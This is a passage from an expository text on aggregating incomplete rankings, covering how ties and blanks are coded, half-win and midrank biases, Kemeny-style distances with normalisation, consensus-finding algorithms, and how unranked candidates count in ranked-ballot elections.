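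The choice between 0 and +1 for a tie matters when an analyst compares two judges' rankings. Henzgen and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Weighting by Tying*, distinguish ties that express indifference from ties that mean the order is unknown. If both judges consider a pair equally good, they agree, and a measure of agreement should score the pair that way. If neither judge's order is known, they might agree or disagree, so the correlation for that pair could be 1 or −1.

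Emond and Mason's coding suits ties that express indifference. Their measure multiplies the matching cells of two judges' matrices and adds the products. If both judges tie a pair, each of its two cells contributes +1. If one judge ties the pair and the other has a strict preference, the cells contribute +1 and −1, which sum to zero. If ties are coded as 0 instead, two judges who tie every pair get no credit for agreeing, and tau-b is undefined (0/0).

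### Where merging the codes does no harm

An analyst who needs only the margin for a single pair can code ties and missing pairs alike. In the original profile of four residents, Ruth prefers the library to the pool, Karl ties them, and Omar and Ines don't compare them if only stated comparisons count. The library's margin is 1 whether Omar's and Ines's pairs are coded as missing or tied, because both add zero. Entering half a vote for each side gives the same margin, since the halves cancel.

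A voting rule that depends only on margins therefore gives the same result under either code. Ding and colleagues characterise such rules when voters may declare ties. They show that, among rules whose result stays the same when every ballot is duplicated, a rule depends only on margins exactly when it meets two conditions. First, adding a voter who ties all the candidates must not change the result, so an all-tied ballot has no more effect than an empty one. Second, the result must not change when two voters break the same tie in opposite ways.

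Recording a missing pair as a tie also makes no difference to some rules that need more than margins, provided they count only strict preferences. It can change the result when a rule also uses the number of voters. One of Ding and colleagues' examples, the strict Pareto rule, eliminates a candidate only if every voter prefers the same other candidate to it. Ruth and Karl both prefer the library to the theatre, and they are the only residents who compared the two. The theatre is eliminated if the rule considers only people who compared the pair. But if Omar and Ines are recorded as indifferent, the preference for the library isn't unanimous and the theatre survives.

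### Ties that contradict each other

Replacing the question marks in Lena's matrix with zeros ties the theatre with both the park and the library, although she prefers the park to the library. No bucket order can represent this, just as none could represent Ines's answer when her blanks were read as ties.

The problem already arises with three items when someone ranks a over b and leaves c blank. Five bucket orders keep a above b:

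- c above a above b
- a and c tied, above b
- a above c above b
- a above b and c, which tie
- a above b above c

In each of them, c is strictly above or below at least one of the other two. A program that accepts only bucket orders must therefore reject the record or add a preference the person never stated.

Programs that process the matrix one pair at a time will run without an error message, so the mistake is easy to miss. The merged record is also a valid semiorder. It looks as if it came from someone who can tell a from b but cannot tell c from either. An analyst checking such records for poor discrimination would find many signs of it, some of them produced only by the coding.

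### Counting blanks as half-wins

Suppose a survey asks 100 people to compare each of two items, X and Y, with the same third item. Only ten people answer the question about X, and nine of them prefer X. All 100 answer the question about Y, and 60 prefer Y.

| | Wins | Losses | Blanks | Share of observed comparisons won | Share with blanks as half-wins | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.54 | +8 |
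| Y | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | +20 |

If each blank counts as half a win, X has 9 + 45 = 54 wins out of 100, and the order of the two items reverses. The margins also put Y ahead. Recording blanks as ties doesn't change the margins, but margins based on ten answers and on 100 answers aren't directly comparable.

Ten answers are weak evidence, so there is some reason to pull X towards one half. The strength of the pull should depend on how many people answered, but recording missing answers as ties makes it depend on how many did not. With the same ten answers, X would score 0.70 in a survey of 20 people and 0.504 in a survey of 1,000. A gentler correction adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to each item. This gives X 10/12, or 0.83, and Y 61/102, or 0.60, which preserves the order of the observed shares.

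The observed share is right only if whether people answered is unrelated to what they prefer. People who prefer X may have been more likely to answer. If 30 of the 90 people who didn't answer would have chosen X, its true share is 0.39. The true share could be anywhere from 0.09, if none of the 90 would have chosen X, to 0.99, if all of them would have.

Measures of agreement have a similar problem with denominators, even when ties and blanks have different codes. Suppose a judge compares only two of five items, and a complete ranking puts those two in the same order. The two rankings agree on the only pair the judge compared, but Emond and Mason's coefficient is only 0.1 because it divides one agreeing pair by all ten possible pairs. Yoo and colleagues divide by the number of pairs that both rankings cover, which gives 1. In their example with eleven judges, one complete ranking outweighed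 ten short ones under the original denominator.

Biologists met the half-win problem when studying dominance among animals. They call a hierarchy linear if one animal dominates all the others, a second dominates all but the first, and so on down. Appleby proposed in 1983 entering ½ for any pair whose relationship is unknown. De Vries (1995), in *An improved test of linearity in dominance hierarchies*, showed that this makes the usual index of linearity systematically too low and can hide a statistically significant hierarchy.

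In a group of three animals, A dominates B and B dominates C, but nobody has seen A and C meet. The linearity index runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the animals' numbers of wins become more unequal. If A dominates C, the wins are 2, 1 and 0 and the index is 1, and if C dominates A, each animal has one win and the index is 0. Deciding the unknown pair by coin toss therefore gives an average index of 0.5. Recording it as a tie gives A and C half a win each, so the wins are 1.5, 1 and 0.5 and the index is only 0.25. *Reducing the bias due to unknown relationships in measuring the steepness* (2022) addresses a related bias in an index that places animal societies on a scale from egalitarian to despotic.

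### Evidence about pairs that nobody compared

Recording a missing pair as a tie can also hide what other comparisons suggest about it. Chebotarev and Shamis give an example with nine judges and four items. Three judges compare items 1 and 2, and all prefer 1. Another three compare 1 with 3 and find them equally good, and the last three find the same for 2 and 4. Nobody compares 3 with 4.

The margins add up to +3 for item 1, −3 for item 2, and 0 for items 3 and 4. But item 3 drew with item 1, which won, and item 4 drew with item 2, which lost. A draw with a stronger opponent is a better result, so item 3 is probably better than item 4.

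A method that treats all judges and all items alike cannot reach this conclusion if it scores each judge's record separately and then adds the scores. The first three judges mention neither item 3 nor item 4, so their records give the two items equal scores. In the middle three records, item 3 is in a tied pair and item 4 is unmentioned, and in the last three the two items swap roles. The totals for 3 and 4 are therefore equal. The difference appears only when the method uses the records jointly.

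Indirect scores do this by basing each item's score on the scores of the items it was compared with. For each comparison, the least-squares method adds the result (+1 for a win, 0 for a tie, −1 for a loss) to the opponent's score, and the item's score is the average of these sums. This amounts to choosing scores whose differences are as close as possible to the observed results. Here the differences can match the results exactly, with items 1 and 3 scoring 0.5 and items 2 and 4 scoring −0.5.

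The generalised row sum is more cautious. It starts from the sum of an item's margins and adjusts it towards the scores of its opponents. For an item i, the score satisfies

sᵢ = ε × Σ(γr − (sᵢ − sⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all of i's comparisons, j is the opponent and r is the result. The parameter ε controls how far indirect evidence counts, and γ equals the number of judges times the number of items, plus 1/ε. With nine judges and four items, the largest value of ε that Chebotarev and Shamis allow is 1/18, which makes γ equal to 54. For item 3, all three results are ties, so s₃ = −(s₃ − s₁)/6, or one seventh of s₁.

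| Item | Sum of margins | Least squares | Generalised row sum | Generalised row sum, blanks entered as ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 0.5 | 6.10 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −0.5 | −6.10 | −3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 |

Both methods rank item 3 above item 4 when the missing comparisons are left blank. When the blanks are recorded as ties, every pair of items has nine comparisons, including nine invented ties between items 3 and 4. Items 3 and 4 are then tied with items 1 and 2 in every comparison, so neither has been compared with stronger items than the other, and item 3 loses its advantage.

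Indirect methods can go wrong in other ways. Chebotarev and Shamis test them against an axiom they call self-consistent monotonicity. It applies when the results of a and b can be paired so that, in each pair, a did at least as well as b against an opponent with at least as high a score, and any unpaired results are wins for a or losses for b. Then a must score at least as high as b, and strictly higher if these results give a any advantage.

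The least-squares method fails this test because an extra win can lower an item's score. Suppose a and b have both beaten c, and c has beaten d. The method puts a and b one point above c, and d one point below it. Now suppose a beats d as well. The scores already put a two points above d, but a win counts as a gap of only one point, so the method lowers a to two thirds of a point above c. Item b, which has one fewer win, is now ahead of a. The generalised row sum satisfies the axiom.

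A method T. Wei proposed in 1952 has a different coding error. It scores each item by the scores of the items it has beaten, so a loss and a missing comparison both contribute zero. An item with an extra defeat can therefore score the same as one that never played. Adding a separate score for losses doesn't fully solve this. Chebotarev and Shamis prove that every method that computes separate scores for wins and losses and then combines them violates their axiom, because some indirect evidence passes through chains in which wins and losses alternate.

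How far to trust the chains is a matter of judgement. Chebotarev and Shamis consider a case where item 4 is the world chess champion and the other three are students. Item 2 would then deserve credit for three draws with the champion, and the order 4, 2, 1, 3 would also satisfy the axiom, though they suggest a further condition to exclude it. The chains also combine comparisons made by different people. Three experts' opinion of items 1 and 3 is useful for judging item 3 against item 4 if the judges are estimating quality, but if they are stating personal tastes, those three may have little in common with the people who compared items 2 and 4.

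### Filling gaps with average ranks

Many analysts work with ranks instead of pairs. When everyone has ranked every item, ordering the items by average rank gives the same result as the Borda count, and *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) defines Borda's method that way. An incomplete ranking leaves some items without a rank, so analysts commonly give them one from the middle of the range.

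*Decision concordance with incomplete expert rankings in manufacturing applications* (Franceschini and Maisano, 2020) defines an item's midrank as the midpoint between the best and worst ranks it could have in any completion of the ranking. Ines's park could come first, second or third, so its midrank is 2. Her library could come second, third or fourth, so its midrank is 3. The pool and the theatre could each come anywhere from first to fourth, so each has a midrank of 2.5.

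Franceschini and Maisano wanted to measure agreement among engineers and designers who may skip items they don't know. The usual measure, Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement and needs a rank for every item. Midranks, which give tied items the average of the ranks they would occupy, allow W and its significance test to keep their usual form. Each person's ranks still add up to the same total, and nobody has to list every full ranking consistent with a partial one, a list that can be very long.

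But a midrank is the half-win code in another form. An item's midrank is one plus the number of items above it, plus half for each item whose order relative to it is unknown. Nothing is known to rank above Ines's park, and its order relative to two others is unknown, so its midrank is 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. Adding up midranks therefore orders the items the same way as adding up margins. In the nine-judge example, items 3 and 4 both total 22.5 and tie again.

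The midpoint of an item's possible ranks may also differ from its average rank. In the 12 completions of Ines's record, the park comes first six times, second four times and third twice, so its average rank is 1.67, while the library's is 3.33. Midranks put the two one place apart, but their average ranks differ by 1.67 places. Franceschini and Maisano say their method assumes that an item's possible ranks are distributed symmetrically around the midpoint, and they suggest studying the actual distribution as a more rigorous alternative.

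Midranks can make missing comparisons look like disagreement. In the main example from Franceschini and Maisano, ten experts rank eight objects, and W is 0.62. Franceschini and Maisano then delete parts of the rankings without changing any of the remaining preferences. W is 0.65 with 73 percent of the comparisons left, 0.33 with 58 percent, and 0.11 with 26 percent, at which point the agreement is no longer statistically significant. W falls because midranks put the missing items in the middle of each ranking, which pulls the totals for all the objects closer together.

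Franceschini and Maisano acknowledge that a tie and a blank can receive the same ranks. If an expert says that two objects are equally good, both get rank 1.5. If she knows neither and skips both, each could be first or second, so both again get 1.5. Franceschini and Maisano propose reporting a measure of uncertainty alongside W, based on how wide the ranges of possible ranks are. This measure would distinguish a tie from a blank, although W itself would still treat them the same.

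### Averaging ranks from lists of different lengths

Leaving the gaps empty and averaging the available ranks causes a separate error. *Effect of Incomplete Meta-dataset on Average Ranking Method* (Abdulrahman and Brazdil, 2016) ranks machine-learning algorithms by their accuracy on different datasets. One algorithm comes fourth of six on one dataset and first of two on another. Its average rank is 2.5, but coming first of two is a much smaller achievement than coming first of six.

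They reject the common fix of placing every missing item just below the last ranked one, because it assumes information that nobody has. Instead, they weight each list by (number of items in the list − 1) / (largest possible number of items − 1). The list of two then has a weight of 1/5, and the algorithm's average becomes (4 × 1 + 1 × 0.2)/1.2 = 3.5.

The weights reduce the influence of short lists but don't put ranks from short and long lists on the same scale. An algorithm that appears only in lists of two and always loses has an average rank of 2, with or without weights. It would finish ahead of one that always came third in lists of six.

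The weights still helped a good deal in practice. Abdulrahman and Brazdil ordered 53 algorithms by average rank, tried them in that order on a new dataset, and measured how far the best one found so far fell short of the best available. With complete data the mean loss was 1.21. After they removed half the results for each dataset, it was 2.51 with plain averages and 1.03 with weighted ones. Removing only 5 percent already raised the loss from plain averages to 2.31. The weighted method's loss with half the results missing was slightly lower than the loss with complete data, probably by chance. They removed results at random, so the experiment doesn't show how either average would perform if researchers had mostly skipped the algorithms they expected to do badly.

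## Finding a consensus ranking by distance when rankings have gaps

Distance methods compare whole rankings instead of scoring each item separately, as averaging ranks does. The analyst chooses a measure of how far apart two rankings are, then looks for the ranking with the smallest total distance to everyone's rankings. John Kemeny proposed this in 1959, and statisticians call the result the median ranking or the Kemeny consensus.

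### Counting reversed pairs

The Kendall distance between two complete rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. It ranges from 0 to n(n−1)/2 for n items. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, note that it equals the number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other.

In the earlier profile of 21 voters, the ranking C > B > D > A disagrees with 10 voters on C and B, 7 on C and D, none on B and D, and 8 on each of the three pairs that include A, for a total of 41 disagreements. Borda's order, B > C > A > D, has 47. No ranking can have fewer than 41, because C > B > D > A agrees with the majority on every pair.

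A Condorcet winner always comes first in the Kemeny consensus. If it were lower, swapping it with the item directly above would change only the order of that pair, and the total distance would fall because a majority prefers the winner. When majorities form a cycle, every ranking contradicts at least one of them, and several rankings may share the smallest total. In the three-voter cycle from the first section, the voters' own rankings tie for the smallest total, which is 4.

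### What a tie should cost

Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell extended the distance to rankings with ties. They code each pair as +1, −1 or 0 for a tie and add up the absolute differences between the two rankings' codes. A reversal adds 2 to the distance, and a pair tied in only one ranking adds 1. Ruth puts the park above the pool and Karl does the opposite, which adds 2. Karl also ties the library with the pool and the park with the theatre, while Ruth orders both pairs, so the total is 4. Many authors halve this scale, as the rest of this section does, so that a reversal adds 1, a one-sided tie adds ½, and Ruth and Karl are 2 apart.

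Kemeny and Snell justified their distance as the only one that satisfies four axioms, which *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking* (2015) recounts. The distance must be a metric, meaning that it is symmetric, is zero only between identical rankings and satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rankings is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Relabelling the items must not change it. If two rankings differ only in how they order one block of items, the distance must depend on that block alone. The last axiom sets the smallest positive distance to 1 on the original scale.

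Ronald Fagin and several co-authors made the cost of a tie adjustable. Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008), in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*, write their distance as

K⁽ᵖ⁾ = D + p(R₁ + R₂),

where D is the number of reversed pairs, R₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking and R₂ is the number tied only in the second. The penalty p lies between 0 and 1. Ruth and Karl are 1 + 2p apart, and p = ½ gives the halved Kemeny-Snell distance.

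*Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) reports that Fagin and his co-authors showed K⁽ᵖ⁾ is a metric when p is at least ½. Smaller values violate the triangle inequality, even with two items. The rankings a > b and b > a are 1 apart, but each is p away from the ranking that ties them, and 2p is less than 1 when p is below ½. Values between 0 and ½ still give what they call a near metric, which stays within constant multiples of a true one. At p = 0, a > b is at distance zero from the tie even though the two rankings differ.

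Each value of p reflects a different view of what a tie means:

- **p = 0** assumes that someone who ties two items would accept either order. If the consensus may contain ties, this makes the method useless, because the ranking that ties everything is at distance zero from every record.
- **p = ½** places a tie halfway between the two orders. It is also the average cost of breaking the tie with a fair coin.
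- **p = 1** makes a one-sided tie as serious as a reversal. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* points out that some well-known methods for rankings with ties use this cost, so they don't minimise the Kemeny distance.

*Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* proves that several metrics for such rankings are within constant multiples of each other. A consensus that is nearly optimal under one metric is therefore within a constant factor of optimal under the others, though the best ranking may differ between metrics.

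A similar question arises for top-k lists when one list contains both items of a pair and the other contains neither. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar add a penalty p to the distance for each such pair, and call p = 0 optimistic and p = ½ neutral. They compare search engines, whose full range of results nobody knows, so they consider only items that appear in at least one of the two lists.

That restriction breaks the triangle inequality for every p. Take the top-2 lists (a, b), (a, c) and (c, d). The first two are 1 apart and the last two are 2 apart, but the first and third are 4 + 2p apart. If p = ½ and every list instead covers the same four items, with unlisted items tied at the bottom, the distances become 2, 3 and 5, and the inequality holds.

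### Comparing only shared items

If a judge never saw the unlisted items, placing them at the bottom of that judge's ranking makes no sense. The projected Kemeny-Snell distance instead compares two rankings using only the items that appear in both. A judge who ranked three proposals out of twelve then affects only the order of those three.

In the town, suppose only the comparisons that residents stated count, so Omar's record is just "pool over park". Two candidates for the consensus are

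- A: library > pool > park > theatre
- B: pool > park > library > theatre

| Resident | Pairs stated | Projected, A | Projected, B | Normalised, A | Normalised, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| Karl | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| Omar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ines | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 5 | 8/6 | 5/6 |

Under the projected distance, A has the smallest possible total. Three other rankings, which tie the library with the pool, the park with the theatre, or both, have the same total. Ruth and Karl largely decide the result, because a candidate ranking can disagree with each of them on up to six pairs but with Omar or Ines on at most one.

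This is how a few judges can override a large majority. Erick Moreno-Centeno, who demonstrated the problem, proposed dividing each distance by the number of pairs that both rankings cover, which gives the normalised columns. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (2021) explains that raw distances to judges who ranked different numbers of items aren't on the same scale. After normalisation, every judge's distance runs from 0 to 1.

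Normalisation makes B the unique best ranking, so the pool replaces the library as the town's top choice. Ines disagrees with A on the only pair she compared, so her distance to A is the maximum, 1. Choosing B instead of A raises Ruth and Karl's combined distance by only 0.5.

Moreno-Centeno and Escobedo (2016), in *Axiomatic aggregation of incomplete rankings*, proved that the normalised distance is the only one that satisfies a set of natural axioms. Yoo and colleagues give matching conditions for their correlation coefficient. Restated for the distance, they are:

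- **Relevance.** Only items that both judges ranked affect the distance.
- **Commutativity.** The order in which the two rankings are compared makes no difference.
- **Neutrality.** Relabelling the items makes no difference.
- **Reduction.** If all the disagreements lie within a subset of items, the distance follows from that subset, after rescaling for the number of shared pairs.
- **Relaxed triangle inequality.** The triangle inequality holds for any three rankings once each keeps only the items that all three contain.
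- **Scaling.** The distance is 0 when the judges agree on every shared pair and 1 when one ranking, restricted to the shared items, has no ties and is the exact reverse of the other.

The triangle inequality has to be relaxed because the distance between judges with no pair in common is zero. Suppose one judge ranks a over b, another ranks b over a, and a third ranks only c and d. The third judge is at distance zero from each of the first two, but the first two are as far apart as possible. The normalised distance is therefore not a metric on incomplete records. This matters little when searching for a consensus, because each candidate ranking includes every item and so shares pairs with every judge who compared anything.

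### The matching correlation coefficients

Statisticians often maximise agreement instead of minimising distance. Emond and Mason's coefficient, described earlier, divides by the total number of pairs of items, while Yoo and colleagues' scaled version divides by only the number of pairs that both judges ranked.

The original denominator keeps the scores of short rankings close to zero. With five items in all, two judges who rank the same two items in opposite orders score only −0.1. With three shared items, the lowest possible score is −0.3, and with four it is −0.6. The scaled coefficient can reach −1 in all three cases.

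Each coefficient corresponds to one of the two distances. Let N be the number of pairs among all n items and s the number of pairs that both rankings cover. Writing τₓ for Emond and Mason's coefficient and τ̂ₓ for the scaled one, Yoo and colleagues' equations become

projected distance = (s − Nτₓ)/2

normalised distance = (1 − τ̂ₓ)/2.

When the candidate rankings are complete, s is the number of pairs a judge compared, so it is the same for every candidate. The ranking with the highest total τₓ therefore has the smallest total projected distance. The same holds for τ̂ₓ and the normalised distance. Emond and Mason had conjectured that no such link existed for incomplete rankings.

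The link explains why τₓ handles gaps badly. In Yoo and colleagues' example with eleven judges, ten judges each compare two of five items, and all ten answers fit the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The eleventh ranks all five items in reverse and is the only judge to compare five of the ten pairs. The order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 conflicts with only that judge, but on all ten pairs, so its total projected distance is 10. Two other orders total 7, and τₓ selects both. Both put item 3 above item 2, although two of the three judges who compared those items preferred item 2. Under the normalised distance, the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 has the lowest total, which is 1.

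### Simulated judges

Yoo and colleagues tested the two coefficients on simulated rankings drawn from a version of the Mallows model, in which rankings closer to a chosen "true" ranking are more likely. In their first experiment, they counted how many rankings tied for the best score, because a committee dividing a budget needs a single ranking. Each profile had 100 judges and 8, 12 or 16 items, and each judge ranked a random selection of the items, between three and nine of them when there were 12. The researchers raised the noise in 20 steps, from near agreement to pure chance, and generated ten profiles at each setting.

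The scaled coefficient never averaged more than 2 best rankings per profile. The original coefficient averaged 42.2 in one setting with 12 items, with a standard deviation of 115.7, so one of the ten profiles must have had more than 300. In that setting, the researchers generated each judge's ranking using only the items the judge saw. When they instead generated a complete ranking and then deleted items, the highest average they report for 12 items was 5.8.

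The normalised distance probably has this advantage partly because it adds fractions with various denominators, so different rankings have equal totals less often. The projected distance adds whole numbers when nobody declares ties, which often makes totals equal. Producing fewer tied results doesn't show that the method chooses a better ranking.

The second experiment tested accuracy with 50 judges and 12 items. Most judges ranked three to six items and stayed close to the true ranking, while a minority of 5 to 20 percent either ranked almost at random or followed the reverse of the true ranking. The researchers gradually increased the number of items the minority ranked, until each of these judges ranked six to nine, and measured the correlation between the consensus and the true ranking.

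When 20 percent of the judges were contrarians who ranked six to nine items each, the average correlation fell to 0.65 under the original coefficient but stayed close to 1 under the scaled one. Random judges lowered the correlation much less because their errors were in different directions.

These results show that normalisation protects a well-informed majority from a hostile minority that ranks more items. The experiment didn't test the case where the judges with the longest rankings are the most careful ones, in which reducing their influence would probably make the consensus worse.

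### Should every judge have equal weight?

Ruth and Karl considered all four projects, and both prefer the library to the park. Ines compared only those two and prefers the park. Normalisation gives Ruth's comparison of the library and the park one sixth of the weight of Ines's. This discards information if the residents are estimating which project would serve the town best and their errors on different pairs are independent, because each comparison is then a separate piece of evidence.

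Yoo and colleagues reply mainly that it would be unfair to give a judge who receives nine proposals more say than one who receives three, since a committee's organisers often decide how many each judge reads, and expertise and schedules also affect the number. On open review sites, giving more weight to longer records could also encourage people to submit spam.

One statistical objection to counting pairs is that it overstates the information in a long ranking, because one person's comparisons are not independent. Someone who ranks six items supplies 15 pairs, but misjudging one item can make five of them wrong. Dividing each ranking's distance by its number of pairs overcorrects, because a ranking of six items then has the same total weight as a single comparison. Intermediate weights are possible, and some voting axioms lead to particular weights based on ballot size.

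Normalisation can also leave people worse off for comparing more pairs. Suppose Ines adds that the theatre is worse than both the park and the library. Everyone who compared the theatre with the library already agreed with her, and both A and B put the theatre last. But Ines has now compared three pairs, so her preference for the park over the library counts for only a third of what it did. A's total falls to 4/6 while B's stays at 5/6. A becomes a best ranking again, tied only with a version that puts the library and the pool level. Ines's truthful extra answers have moved the library above the park, against her own preference. A judge who cares mainly about one pair would do better to compare only that pair.

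Yoo and colleagues also discuss an objection to scores of exactly 1 or −1 for incomplete rankings. Two judges who agree on their only shared pair might disagree about everything else, so it seems too strong to say they agree perfectly. Yoo and colleagues call this the epistemic view, because it treats a blank as a preference that exists but is unknown. They reply that they want to combine only what judges explicitly stated. That approach suits a committee that splits up its proposals better than it suits an analyst who wants to predict the judges' full rankings.

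### Distances that give blanks a meaning

Some distances use the pairs that a ranking leaves unstated. One family distinguishes four relations between items A and B: A is preferred, B is preferred, the person is indifferent between them, or they are incomparable. In the version Yoo and colleagues describe, a pair that two people order in opposite ways adds 2 to the distance, and a pair that one person orders and the other leaves unevaluated adds 5/3. On the halved scale, these values are 1 and 5/6.

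Another approach measures the distance between completions of the two records. Brandenburg and colleagues study the nearest-neighbour distance, which uses the closest pair of completions, and the Hausdorff distance. When one record is complete, the Hausdorff distance is the distance from it to the other's farthest completion. A third option is to average the distance over all completions. Ruth's complete ranking disagrees with Ines's single comparison, and the three rules give very different distances between them.

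| Distance between Ruth and Ines | Value |
|---|---|
| Projected | 1 |
| Nearest completion | 1 |
| Average over completions | 3.5 |
| Blanks cost 5/6 | 5.17 |
| Farthest completion | 6 |

The highest possible value in each row except the first is 6, the number of pairs among four projects. The projected distance can't exceed 1 here because Ines compared only one pair.

If each blank added 5/6 to the distance, Ines would be 4.17 from Ruth even if they agreed about the library and the park. That is farther than a complete ranking that reverses four of Ruth's six pairs. The penalty makes sense for the councillor who judged the library and the pool incomparable, since a strict order contradicts her opinion, but not for a pair nobody asked about. It also doesn't affect which complete ranking without ties is chosen, because each blank adds the same amount to every candidate ranking's distance.

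The nearest-completion distance can exceed the projected one. If Ruth had put the pool between the library and the park, the two rankings would still disagree on one shared pair, so their projected distance would be 1. But the nearest completion would be 2 away, because moving the park above the library means at least one of them must also pass the pool. Brandenburg and colleagues note that the nearest-completion distance isn't a metric, while the Hausdorff distance is.

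For two top-k lists, Fagin and colleagues prove that averaging over completions gives exactly K⁽ᵖ⁾ with p = ½. With other incomplete rankings, averaging adds preferences that the person never stated. The park comes above the pool in two thirds of Ines's completions, because an item that has won a comparison tends to rank high, so averaging treats her as partly favouring the park over the pool. Averaging also gives a positive distance between two identical incomplete records, since their completions can differ.

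In the town, averaging selects A, as the projected distance does. Ines's stated preference counts as one full comparison, but so does each of Ruth's and Karl's.

### When the consensus contains ties

Most of these methods allow ties in the consensus. Suppose x judges prefer a to b, y prefer b to a and t tie them. With p = ½, ranking a above b adds y + t/2 to the total distance, and tying them adds (x + y)/2. For a single pair, a tie therefore gives the smallest distance only if t exceeds the difference between x and y.

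If no judge declares a tie, at least one of the best consensus rankings has no ties. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* proves this by putting any group of tied items in the consensus in some order, then in the reverse order. Whatever one order adds to the total distance, the other subtracts, so at least one of them is as good as the tie.

The optimal bucket order problem produces ties more readily than the Kemeny consensus. It starts from the proportion of judges who prefer one item to the other in each pair and looks for the bucket order closest to those proportions, coding a tie as ½. If 51 of 100 judges prefer a to b, this method ties the two items because 0.51 is much closer to ½ than to 1. The Kemeny consensus puts a first because the total distance from the judges' rankings is then 49, compared with 50 for a tie. A committee that considers a two-vote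 lead meaningless may prefer the tie.

The coding of top-k lists can also create ties in the consensus. Suppose three of ten voters list a and leave out b, while the other seven list neither. If the seven count as tying the items, t is 7 and the margin is 3, so a tie adds the least distance for the pair. If unlisted pairs don't count, t is 0 and a ranks above b. The same study shows that the two codings always agree when the consensus can't contain ties. When ties are allowed, coding unlisted items as tied favours ties between rarely listed items, whatever the voters think of them.

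### Finding the best ranking

The total distance is easy to calculate for one candidate ranking, but there are too many candidates to check. Ten items have 102,247,563 possible rankings when ties are allowed. Finding a Kemeny consensus is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. Brandenburg and colleagues report that the problem is NP-hard even with four complete rankings. With general partial orders under the nearest-neighbour distance, it is NP-hard with only two, and even measuring the distance between a partial order and a complete ranking is hard. Distances between bucket orders are much easier to calculate. Bansal and Fernández-Baca do this in time that grows only slightly faster than the number of items.

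Exact methods first combine the judges' matrices into one. For τₓ they simply add the matrices, while for τ̂ₓ they first divide each judge's entries by m(m−1), where m is the number of items that judge ranked. After that, the time needed to test a candidate ranking doesn't depend on the number of judges.

Branch and bound starts with a complete ranking from a quick method and records its penalty, which is how far it falls short of the best score imaginable. It then builds other rankings one item at a time, placing each new item above, below or level with those already placed. If a partly built ranking already has a larger penalty than the best complete one found so far, the algorithm drops it and every ranking that extends it. Yoo and colleagues' version returns every best ranking, which they needed for counting ties. On some of their noisy profiles with 16 items, it ran out of memory or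 was still unfinished after 24 hours.

Integer programming expresses the problem as a linear score with linear constraints, so that general-purpose software can solve it. For each ordered pair, a variable rᵢⱼ is 1 if item i is above or level with item j, and −1 otherwise. Two constraints make the variables describe a real ranking:

rᵢⱼ + rⱼᵢ ≥ 0

rᵢⱼ − rᵢₖ − rₖⱼ ≥ −1.

The first constraint prevents two items from each being ranked below the other. The second requires that if i is at least level with k, and k with j, then i is at least level with j. Yoo and colleagues found this method faster than branch and bound, but it is only guaranteed to find one best ranking. Exact methods still need a lot of computation for a few hundred items, especially when judges disagree.

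Larger problems need approximations, some of which guarantee a total Kendall distance within a fixed factor of the minimum. One uses Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each item moves between two rankings. For complete rankings, the footrule is between one and two times the Kendall distance, so the best ranking under the footrule has a total Kendall distance at most twice the minimum. That ranking is easy to find by matching items to positions. *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* describes a randomised method for rankings with ties that has the same factor of two on average, and another with a factor of 3/2.

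Simple scores can also work well. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) discusses a method that orders candidates by their total weighted defeats and guarantees a ranking whose total distance is at most five times the minimum. In experiments, the Copeland method, which counts pairwise wins, tended to get closer to the best ranking.

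*Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* introduces the search method BOLT, which starts from several such rankings. It moves one item at a time, into a gap or an existing group of ties, as long as the total distance falls. For any fixed order of the items, it can also find the best way to divide them into tied groups without trying all 2ⁿ⁻¹ divisions.

Finding the ranking with the exact minimum distance may not be worth the effort. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods* tested aggregation methods as the last step in predicting rankings with ties. Variants of Borda and Copeland that tie items with close scores did better on incomplete data than the leading approximation to the optimal bucket order.

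## Counting ballots that leave candidates unranked

Most voters in ranked elections leave some candidates off their ballots. In *Proportional Representation in Practice*, Bardal, Brill and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 5.5 million ballots from 1,070 multi-seat Scottish council elections. Only 13 percent of the ballots were complete, and 14 percent ranked only one candidate. A voting rule therefore has to specify how unranked candidates count.

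### Tied for last, or not comparable

Election officials and voting theorists usually treat the candidates a voter leaves unranked as tied for last. The alternative is to treat an unranked candidate as not comparable to anyone, so a ballot counts only in contests between two candidates the voter ranked. Ding and colleagues note that some voting websites offer this option.

The choice can change the winner. Suppose seven people vote on three candidates:

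| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 4 | A |
| 2 | B > A > C |
| 1 | C > B > A |

Suppose four voters rank only A, two rank B first, A second and C third, and one ranks C first, B second and A third. If unranked candidates are tied for last, A beats B by 4 to 3 and C by 6 to 1, so A is the Condorcet winner. If unranked candidates aren't comparable to A, the four ballots that rank only A have no effect. B then beats A by 3 to 0 and C by 2 to 1, so B is the Condorcet winner even though a majority ranked A first.

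Counting only comparisons between ranked candidates makes a vote for one candidate equivalent to a blank ballot, which would be strange in a public election. It makes more sense when a reader has read only one of ten shortlisted books and so can't compare it with the others.

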